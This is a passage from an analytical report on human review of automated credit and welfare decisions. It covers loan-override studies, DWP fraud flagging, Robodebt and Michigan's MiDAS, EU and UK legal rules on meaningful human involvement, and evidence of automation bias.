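The bound tightens as the model gets better at separating borrowers who default from those who don't, because fewer errors are left to correct. Tasche got similar values for a lopsided scale of 17 grades, so he suggests the simple formula as a rule of thumb.

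One example compares two models with accuracy ratios of 25% and 75%, at a default rate of 5%. Borrowers who default and borrowers who repay are spread over much the same grades under the weaker model, and overlap far less under the stronger one. The bell-curve formula gives bounds of about 41% for the weaker model and 21% for the stronger one.

The second figure is very generous when applied to 1,000 borrowers. Fifty of them default, and the stronger model rates about 10 of those as safe. It also rates about 198 of the 950 survivors as risky, so survivors account for 95% of its roughly 208 errors. Tasche notices this imbalance and says that experts should move only borrowers the model has very clearly misrated, which is one reason he calls the figure an upper bound.

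A more basic problem is that most of the 198 were not misjudged. About 237 borrowers are rated risky and 40 of them, or 17%, default. A borrower with a 17% risk will probably not default, so the rating was reasonable even for those who did not. A model that used every available fact perfectly could still have a natural error rate of 21%, and the right number of overrides would then be zero. The bound can show that a bank whose experts change half the ratings is changing too many, but it can't show how many they should change.

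### What the override rate leaves out

A low override rate is weak evidence that the overrides are sound. For a score with an AUC of 0.70, Tasche's formula would allow overrides in 36% of cases. US federal probation officers overrode the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) in 10.6% of cases, and its predictions still got worse.

An override rate doesn't show whether reviewers picked the right cases, or whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk. Tasche therefore wants banks to compare how well ratings separate defaulters from non-defaulters before and after overrides, and to investigate if most overrides go in one direction. If experts keep downgrading borrowers, for example, the model's default probabilities may be too low for everyone. He warns against judging single cases. Even if an expert moves a borrower from the worst grade to the best and the borrower then defaults, the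 default could be bad luck.

These checks suit the corporate lending Tasche has in mind, where a bank rates each existing borrower at least once a year and can usually see what happened to the companies its experts downgraded. A consumer lender cannot make the same comparison for applicants it refuses. Banks that lend to very safe borrowers may have too few defaults to compare, so Tasche wanted a bound they could calculate in advance.

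### Field tests of loan officers' judgement

Tasche wrote that both banks and regulators considered models inferior, in principle, to careful expert assessment. But he also cited a 2012 working paper on small-business ratings, in which Brown and colleagues concluded that loan officers' widespread use of discretion "may not result in more accurate assessments" of borrowers. Tasche replied that most of the banks in their data did not have to meet the international standards for banks that use their own ratings to calculate the capital they must hold. That might explain a poor result, but it doesn't show that officers at other banks do better.

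Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to other businesses on credit. The suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. In November 2018 the service gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for changing the recommended limit and told them to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

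Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, but their total lending did not change. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell 13% more than in the control group's, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies.

The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with social media, the slider made no detectable difference to payment. This fits the first premise well, because a supplier that deals with a small firm every week may know things about it that aren't in any database, but has less to add when the model has plenty of data.

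Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results than the control group. Their sales orders also grew much more, so they may have accepted the risk on purpose. In a study that measures only repayment, such decisions would look like bad forecasts, as would overrides made out of mercy.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about cutoffs. Suppliers changed the size of a credit limit, and the team could only guess at outright refusals. Two months is too short to see most losses. The control group could also depart from the model to some degree, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board, and the team had not registered in advance which groups of customers it would compare.

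An experiment in car loans had the opposite result. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large American lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. According to slides for the paper, the lender randomly assigned each application to an algorithm or a human underwriter. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, where one might expect judgement to be most valuable. They also did worse near thresholds where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. The underwriters decided whole applications themselves, so the study doesn't test how well they would have done by correcting a few of the algorithm's decisions. They probably also knew less about the borrowers than the suppliers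 in Costello's study did, since suppliers deal regularly with their customers.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing overrides than earlier work. It uses records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on human decisions until 2020, then on AI alone. Since mid-2023, its loan officers have made the decisions with an AI recommendation available. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into a database). They added less when they had reasons to act against the company's interests. This agrees with what Costello and colleagues found about private companies.

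*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. This is evidence for the fourth premise, since a reviewer who defers to the AI can't correct it. However, encouraging disagreement would be risky where officers have nothing to add.

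### Who reviews a consumer loan

The field experiments offer little evidence on how a case reaches a reviewer. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Crediting Humans* for German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The team, led from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, held a roundtable and interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders.

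The bank's system combines its own data on the applicant with an outside credit score, usually from the credit bureau Schufa, and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and decides largely independently.

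Front-desk staff meet the applicant and can see the credit score, but HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) explains that they cannot decide clear cases. The risk analyst can decide yellow cases but knows the applicant mainly from financial data. So front-desk staff are the most likely to learn something new about the applicant, but they usually can't act on it unless they get the case handled outside the system.

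A lender has little at stake in the yellow cases it sends to a human, because they are near the cutoff. With the earlier gains and losses, it gains 1.2 on average from an applicant with an 8% risk of default and loses 1.2 on average from one with a 12% risk. The FDIC describes American banks that also send a band of scores around the cutoff to human review.

The large errors are among the greens and reds. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded that he had no income. This is close to a broken-leg case, because anyone who hears the facts can see why the formula fails. He needed someone at the bank to notice and arrange a manual decision. Another interviewee pointed out that online forms have no free-text field for explaining such circumstances, so a similar applicant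 might be refused online.

Züger and colleagues conclude that human knowledge is still indispensable for exceptions like this. Their interviews are good evidence that exceptions exist. They can't show how often staff recognise them correctly, because the study compared no decisions with repayment and many interviewees were describing the value of their own profession.

Some of the interviews suggest less useful overrides. A financial researcher described a lender that will refuse a loan if an employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything looks good, although this is more common with property loans. The lender will never learn whether the feeling behind such an intuitive high-side override was right. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A reviewer can infer almost nothing about a sector's default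 rate from one default without also knowing how many of the sector's firms repaid.

Staff also misunderstood the system. Several who worked with it every day called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. HIIG warns that people who misunderstand a system in these ways may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

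### Whether loan reviewers know the default rate

No published study appears to have compared loan reviewers' estimates of how often their applicants default with the lender's records. The German interviews covered how staff understood the technology, not what they knew about default rates. An analyst needs to know the default rate among all yellow cases but would struggle to learn it, because she sees outcomes only for those she approved.

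The closest evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Hoong, who told loan specialists the repayment rate. They recruited 149 Americans with an average of 12 years' experience and showed them simplified versions of real loan applications. Each specialist first made ten practice decisions without help. The researchers then told them how well they had done and that 66% of applicants repaid on time, a figure they could look up again later. The specialists then made 50 more decisions, with different kinds of help from an AI model or none. They earned ten cents for every correct decision, so they should have approved anyone more likely than not to repay.

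| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Specialists with the application only | 68% |
| Specialists with the AI's probability | 70% |
| Specialists told whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Following the AI every time | 82% |

With the application alone, the specialists did barely better than someone who knew only the base rate. Most of them approved when their own estimate was above 50%, so the errors came from the estimates. Specialists who neglected base rates more on a separate test were less accurate without the AI. Giving reviewers the right base rate evidently doesn't ensure that they use it properly.

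The specialists had no information about the applicants beyond what the AI had, so departing from its recommendation was, on average, a mistake. They did so often because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The simple yes-or-no message helped by making them follow the AI more often, but the same kind of message with a threshold of 30% or 70% did no better than having no AI at all.

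Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders' models increasingly have all the information an underwriter has, in which case a plain recommendation may be the better format. A plain recommendation would suit Costello's suppliers less well. A reviewer with private information needs to know whether the model's estimate is 51% or 99%, because that determines how strong her evidence must be to justify an override.

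## Human review of automated benefit decisions

Benefit agencies automate three kinds of decision, and a reviewer needs to know something different for each.

A risk flag marks a claim as likely to contain fraud or error, and an official then decides whether to stop or reclaim the money. Profiling predicts a person's outcome, usually how long they will be out of work, and assigns support based on that prediction. An entitlement formula applies a benefit's rules to recorded facts, such as earnings, to calculate what a person should receive or owes.

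Flags and profiles are predictions, so the reviewer needs to know what share of claims are wrong, or what share of job seekers stay unemployed for a long time. An entitlement formula does not predict anything, so she has to check the facts and the law, and a base rate only helps her judge how hard to look for a mistake.

### What review does to a fraud flag

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims and 1% of them are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. Two reviewers each check every flag. The first confirms 90% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. The second expects most flags to be right and confirms 95% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones.

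| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the model | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Confirmed by the first reviewer | 720 | 1,485 | 33% |
| Confirmed by the second reviewer | 760 | 2,970 | 20% |

The second reviewer catches 40 more wrong claims than the first, but she also wrongly confirms flags against 1,485 more people, or about 37 for each extra wrong claim she catches. Her high expectation matters most when the evidence is weak, for instance when a claimant doesn't answer a letter.

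Even the first reviewer is wrong about two of every three people whose flags she confirms. For half of her confirmations to be right, she would have to be about six times as likely to confirm a true flag as a false one. If she still confirmed 90% of true flags, she could confirm no more than about 15% of false ones. To be that accurate, she would probably need evidence that settles most cases, such as payslips or a tenancy agreement.

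The 14% also covers every kind of wrong claim. If half of the wrong claims are honest mistakes, only 7% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, and a reviewer deciding whether to impose a fraud penalty should start from 7%.

### Advances of Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the best-documented fraud flag currently in operation. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP used to require a face-to-face meeting before paying an advance. It now uses data-driven checks, including a machine-learning model that refers high-risk requests to a caseworker, who approves or declines them.

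According to DWP's *UC Advances Model* (2025), the caseworker sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. Couling, a DWP official quoted in Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*, told MPs that giving decision-makers false positives was one of the department's protections against bias. Because the caseworker can't tell what the model predicted, it is hard for her to defer to it, and she can't use the prediction as evidence.

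DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". The figure makes sense if DWP drew the same fraction of each group, or reweighted the results, so that the sample resembles all the requests the model scored. A flagged request is then about 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one. An unweighted sample split half and half couldn't produce this figure, because the high-risk group's fraud rate would be at most twice the sample's, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud.

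This flag is much weaker than the one in the invented example, which raised the probability from 1% to 14%. If 1% of requests for advances were fraudulent, about 3% of the flagged ones would be. The true base rate is very uncertain. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million, or up to 7.5%, to fraud and error. If the share of requests affected by fraud or error were similar to the share of money lost, at most about 22% of flags would be correct.

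The ratio of 2.9 also depends on the caseworkers, because DWP counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, and the comparison doesn't test whether the refusals were right. If caseworkers refuse some honest requests in both groups, the real ratio is higher. If the superficial details that lead the model to flag a request also make caseworkers suspicious, the real ratio is lower.

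A flag also means different things for different people. The next table compares each group with a reference group. The reference groups are people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants, and people who reported no illness.

| Group | How often the model flags them | How often caseworkers refuse the flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
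| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

If 20% of flags were right for people aged 35 to 44, about 24% would be right for the youngest group and 12% for those aged 55 to 65. A caseworker who carried one rate in her head for all of them would be too suspicious of older claimants. (For the few claimants aged 66 or over, who made up 0.1% of the data, the model raised flags 49 times as often and caseworkers refused 0.23 times as often.)

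A flag on a couple is only a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal as a flag on a single person, so most flagged couples are probably false alarms. DWP still treats the result for couples as good, because the model flags them less often and caseworkers also refuse them less often. The department is more worried about foreign nationals, and plans to retrain the model. A flag on a foreign applicant is about as reliable as a flag on a British one, but the model is unfair to honest foreign applicants because it is more than twice as likely to flag them as honest British applicants.

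False flags do limited harm in this scheme. When a caseworker approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day, and someone who is refused can apply again.

The savings look small too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a letter in which the head of the department says caseworkers rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

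Nobody outside DWP can work out how often caseworkers disagree with the model, because the department has published the number of refusals but not the number of flags. In its official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the scale of use and enters "N/A" under required training. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and what share were upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation.

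This design probably gives reviewers the freedom to act, which is the fourth premise of the argument for overrides. We don't know whether caseworkers start from a sensible probability or how good their decisions are.

### Five base rates for one benefit

A caseworker looking up how often Universal Credit claims are wrong would find several official figures. The first three figures in the table are for 2025–26 and the last two are for 2024–25.

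| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | Share of all benefit spending lost to fraud |
| 6.8% | Share of Universal Credit spending lost to fraud |
| 8.5% | Share of Universal Credit spending overpaid for any reason |
| 20% | Share of Universal Credit claims found incorrect in targeted reviews |
| 24% | Share of Universal Credit claims found incorrect in a random sample |

The first figure comes from the same parliamentary answer, and the next two from the *Report on Accounts* (2026), the yearly assessment by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. All three are shares of money, which makes them a poor guide to the chance that a given claim is wrong, since a thousand small errors can cost less than ten large frauds. A caseworker needs to know what share of claims are wrong, preferably among claims like the ones she reviews.

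Targeted Case Review is a programme in which staff check existing benefit claims that are at risk of being incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that it grew from seven agents in February 2022 to 3,100 Department for Work and Pensions staff by April 2024, plus about 2,600 contractors by January 2025. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, saving an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per review.

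DWP expected to find errors in 24% of the claims it targeted but found them in 20%, while the error rate in a random sample was 24%. Random selection therefore appears to find more errors, but DWP says the figures aren't comparable because the random sample includes any error of 10p or more and the targeted reviews look for larger ones. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether the targeting works. Counting errors above the same amount in both groups would show whether it does. Because the random sample's 24% includes errors as small as 10p, it also overstates the chance that a claimant owes a substantial sum.

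Reviewers may also lack the information they need. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems are not fully integrated, so staff can't see everything the department holds about a claimant. A reviewer might therefore treat an undeclared benefit as suspicious even though another part of DWP is paying it. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) present *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* as the first empirical study of the programme. It draws on interviews with 22 claimants, which can show what a review is like for them but not how often reviewers reach the right answer.

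*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, and that staff would still make every decision. If the model works, a larger share of the reviewed claims will be wrong, and reviewers used to the old rate will have to adjust.

All these figures leave out people who receive too little. DWP estimates that about a tenth of people on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, get less than they are eligible for, mostly because they haven't reported that their condition has worsened. Reviewers who work from fraud flags are unlikely to see these cases.

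### The Dutch childcare scandal and Amsterdam's pilot

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. The officials did not know why a score was high, so they had no specific concern to check. This may well have made them too ready to trust the score.

The worst harm came instead from full repayment demands over small mistakes. If a document was missing, for example, or a parent had not paid part of their own contribution, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Courts upheld this reading of the law for years, and tens of thousands of parents were affected. A parliamentary inquiry blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Even an official who knew the exact base rate of errors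 would have ruined families who had made real ones, because the law, read this way, did not let her demand less.

From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that used 15 data points to label each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked the label. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent eight months testing the model, the city wanted it to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform human caseworkers.

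The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that Amsterdam revised its model after tests before the pilot showed bias. Some biases remained in live use, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

The employees who checked the labels could hardly have discovered that the model flagged women too often. An employee who reviews one file at a time may clear a woman who was wrongly flagged, but detecting the pattern requires a count across all applications. Amsterdam's safeguard worked because the city made such a count during a limited trial and was willing to act on it. The city was reviewing the whole system, so this result isn't evidence that employees are good at overriding individual decisions.

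### Profiling the unemployed

Poland began profiling everyone registered as unemployed in 2014. Job centre staff asked each person a fixed set of questions, and a formula used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. According to HIIG, 2% of people had the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, people with the third profile were less likely to get help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned that profile.

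Staff could change a profile but reportedly changed very few, even though they plainly disliked the formula. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to move a person to another category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool also deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal. The premise that failed most clearly was therefore that staff and the unemployed were free to act.

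Clerks had no useful base rate either. The formula put 33% of people in the third profile, but clerks could not tell from that figure how many of them would have stayed out of work, or whether a training course would have helped them. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that measured what caseworkers believed before and after they saw a prediction. It covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people newly registered as unemployed in 2013 and 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker estimated how long the person would need to find a job. An algorithm also estimated this from about 250 variables, and caseworkers saw its estimate for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The canton hoped they would use the estimates to give early help to people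 at risk of long-term unemployment.

Caseworkers expected people to be out of work for about 140 days on average and the algorithm predicted about 156, but the actual average was around 220. Both were also poor at predicting who would be out of work longer than others. When a caseworker's estimate was 100 days longer for one person than for another, the actual difference was about 33 days on average. When the algorithm's estimates differed by the same amount, the actual difference was 4 days on average.

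Even so, about 60% of the algorithm's predictions were in the right direction from the caseworker's own estimate. The base rate probably explains part of this. Caseworkers usually guessed too low and the algorithm's predictions were somewhat higher, so they would often have moved caseworkers in the right direction even if they contained no information about the individual. Telling every caseworker that the average was 220 days might have helped more, and would have taken almost no effort.

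The caseworkers did react to the predictions, but they gave extra attention to the wrong people. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those jobseekers found work sooner. Jobseekers with long predicted spells got no comparable increase in attention. Sanctions, assignments to training and other programmes, and the number of job applications required hardly changed for anyone.

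Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves. If the algorithm predicts 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 150, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong, whereas nobody is surprised when a difficult case takes long. An ordinary preference for easy cases fits less well, because caseworkers without the algorithm did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. The self-protection explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess about motive because the experiment didn't vary what supervisors could see. The bail judges in Albright's study seem to have been in the opposite position, since a lenient recommendation gave them some protection from blame if things went wrong.

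These caseworkers had formal authority over every decision, but fear of blame still seems to have shaped how they used it. Better predictions might have made the problem worse by giving supervisors a more credible standard for judging caseworkers' decisions.

### Formulas that produced debts

For entitlement formulas, the nearest thing to a base rate is the rate of what DWP calls official error, meaning payments that are wrong because of the agency's own action, delay or mistaken assessment. In 2025–26, DWP overpaid £1.1 billion and underpaid £1.2 billion through official error, each less than 0.5% of benefit spending. The split between official and claimant error is disputed. DWP sometimes counts a claimant's failure to declare another benefit as claimant error even though its own records show the payment, a practice the National Audit Office has objected to since 2018–19.

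A low average like this can hide a formula that is wrong nearly every time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have been earning all year. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt they largely left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

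In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Telling reviewers how common overpayment was would not have made the scheme lawful, because the law required a fact that the formula didn't have. The government needed to get that fact or drop the claim.

Michigan made a similar mistake with its unemployment insurance. Its computer system, MiDAS, screened claims for fraud and in many cases also issued fraud findings with no human involved. A state review of 22,427 of these automatic findings from October 2013 to August 2015 found that 93% were wrong (Associated Press, 2017).

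Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for 14,454 of them. The agency upheld 7,582 findings of fraud and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, averaging over 13 weeks would make her appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

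The error rate was 93% without human involvement and 47.5% with it, but the cases that reached staff were probably different from the start, perhaps because the claimant had replied or the evidence was stronger. If only 7% of the original suspicions in the second group had been right, staff would have had to be about 15 times as likely to confirm a true suspicion as a false one to produce the lower rate. The better reviewer in the invented example was only three times as likely. The figures do show that staff took part in thousands of false findings of fraud. For most of the findings later reversed, weekly wages would have been the obvious thing to check, so the premise that failed was that reviewers had the information they needed.

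Review worked in Michigan when the agency rechecked its own decisions. The agency had stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. By then, tens of thousands of people had been accused, and the state looked into the automated cases only after a member of Congress asked for an inquiry. A much smaller check would have been enough to reveal the problem. If the agency had examined 100 randomly chosen automatic findings in the first few months and found 93 wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would have been about 86% to 97%.

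## Rules on human review and tests of review designs

Michigan's agency rechecked its fraud findings under political pressure. In the European Union and the UK, people have a legal right to human review of many automated decisions. The rules there cover the reviewer's authority and training in some detail, but include little about how often the system is wrong and nothing about base rates.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

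Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make such decisions under a contract, with the person's consent or where a statute allows them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

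The article does not describe the person who intervenes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, quotes European guidance that says the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation might escape it by having an employee sign each one. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked Schufa how it had worked out her score. Schufa explained its method only in outline, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

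The judgment contains little evidence on how far the bank relied on the score. The court accepted the German referring court's account that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, but it set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

A test of reliance also can't distinguish sensible deference from blind deference. Staff who rarely override an accurate score, because they rarely know anything it leaves out, draw on it strongly. If they instead reversed a third of scores on gut feeling, they would not be drawing on it strongly, but their decisions might be worse.

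The EU's AI Act (2024) classes most AI systems for judging creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A simple formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act, which does not count fixed rules written by people as AI.

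Makers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the organisation, and no article expressly requires the organisation to show the figures to the reviewer. Overall accuracy would not help her much, because it can be high even when most positive results are wrong. The invented score classifies 78% of people correctly, but its positive predictive value is 25%.

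As passed, the Act applied these duties to credit and benefit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender or agency should check which date is in force.

The UK used to forbid automated decisions with some exceptions, and now allows most of them with safeguards. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The parallel provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same definition.

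The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should look at every case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Spot checks therefore don't count. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

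Separate duties apply when someone challenges a solely automated decision. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should receive all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It should also track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault. This tracking is sensible, but it covers only the decisions people choose to challenge. If reviewers change 40 of 100 challenged decisions, the error rate among 10,000 unchallenged decisions is still unknown.

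The draft does not ask organisations to tell reviewers the system's error rate. An older ICO text came closer. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted training to give reviewers "a sense of how often the system could be wrong". The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, recommends target accuracy rates and a log of every override with its reasons, but the test results go to senior managers.

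| Rule | Authority | Competence | Error rates | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance | In guidance | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | For the organisation, not expressly for the reviewer | No |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | "Limitations" and "risks", without figures | No |

An organisation could therefore comply with all of these rules while its reviewers start from the wrong probability in every case.

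### Green's critique and the case for review

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can then answer complaints about its algorithm by saying that a human makes the decision.

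Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by staff of the EU's data protection supervisor, largely agrees. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that reviewers have real authority, that they know what to do, and that a human and a machine together do better than either alone. In Poland's job centres, for example, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to a jobseeker's profile because they feared scrutiny from above.

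None of the twelve assumptions concerns base rates. The paper recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which can reduce automation bias. But reviewers can't learn from these examples how common failures are, and a reviewer who has just studied twenty may expect more failures in her own files than there are.

An experiment by Sele and Chugunova supports Green's worry about legitimacy, because the option to override made an algorithm more acceptable without directing corrections to where they were needed. They asked 292 people online to choose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's for a prediction task. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust its answer. Yet those monitoring the algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations,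 as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) also reports. The participants were not professionals, so the result is more a reason for concern about caseworkers and loan officers than a measure of how they behave.

The main reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof and colleagues, 2023) lists justifying decisions, protecting dignity and assigning responsibility among the roles a human can play. Someone refused a benefit can argue with an official, and a court can ask the official for reasons.

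This reply is much stronger for appeals than for routine sign-off. A claimant who appeals usually brings facts that the formula lacked, and her appeal identifies a case that needs attention. This provides much of what the first two premises of the argument for overrides require. A caseworker who approves 200 results a day gets neither the extra facts nor any sign of which cases need attention.

The European Union paper uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for a system she could not control. Naming a responsible reviewer makes an institution more accountable only if the reviewer has the time, information and power to decide differently.

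Under UK law, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Articles 22A to 22D, which include the specific right to contest it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* lets employers choose between involving a human and applying the safeguards. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the draft guidance therefore covers an "extremely narrow area". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Unless a court looks closely at what the employee did, an applicant whose file an employee glanced at could have fewer rights than one whom no human considered.

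### Evidence of automation bias

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also misled, though less often, rating 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

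Explanations don't reliably help either. The European Union paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations that came with an easily understood explanation made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

Reviewers may also accept a bad recommendation because it suits their employer. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

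A high rate of agreement does not by itself show automation bias. An audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing domestic violence, found that officers kept its risk level in 95% of cases. If officers seldom had information the tool lacked, 95% could be about right. To test for automation bias, an auditor would have to check whether officers also agreed with the tool when it was wrong. The Allegheny study made this kind of check.

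### Judging before seeing the score

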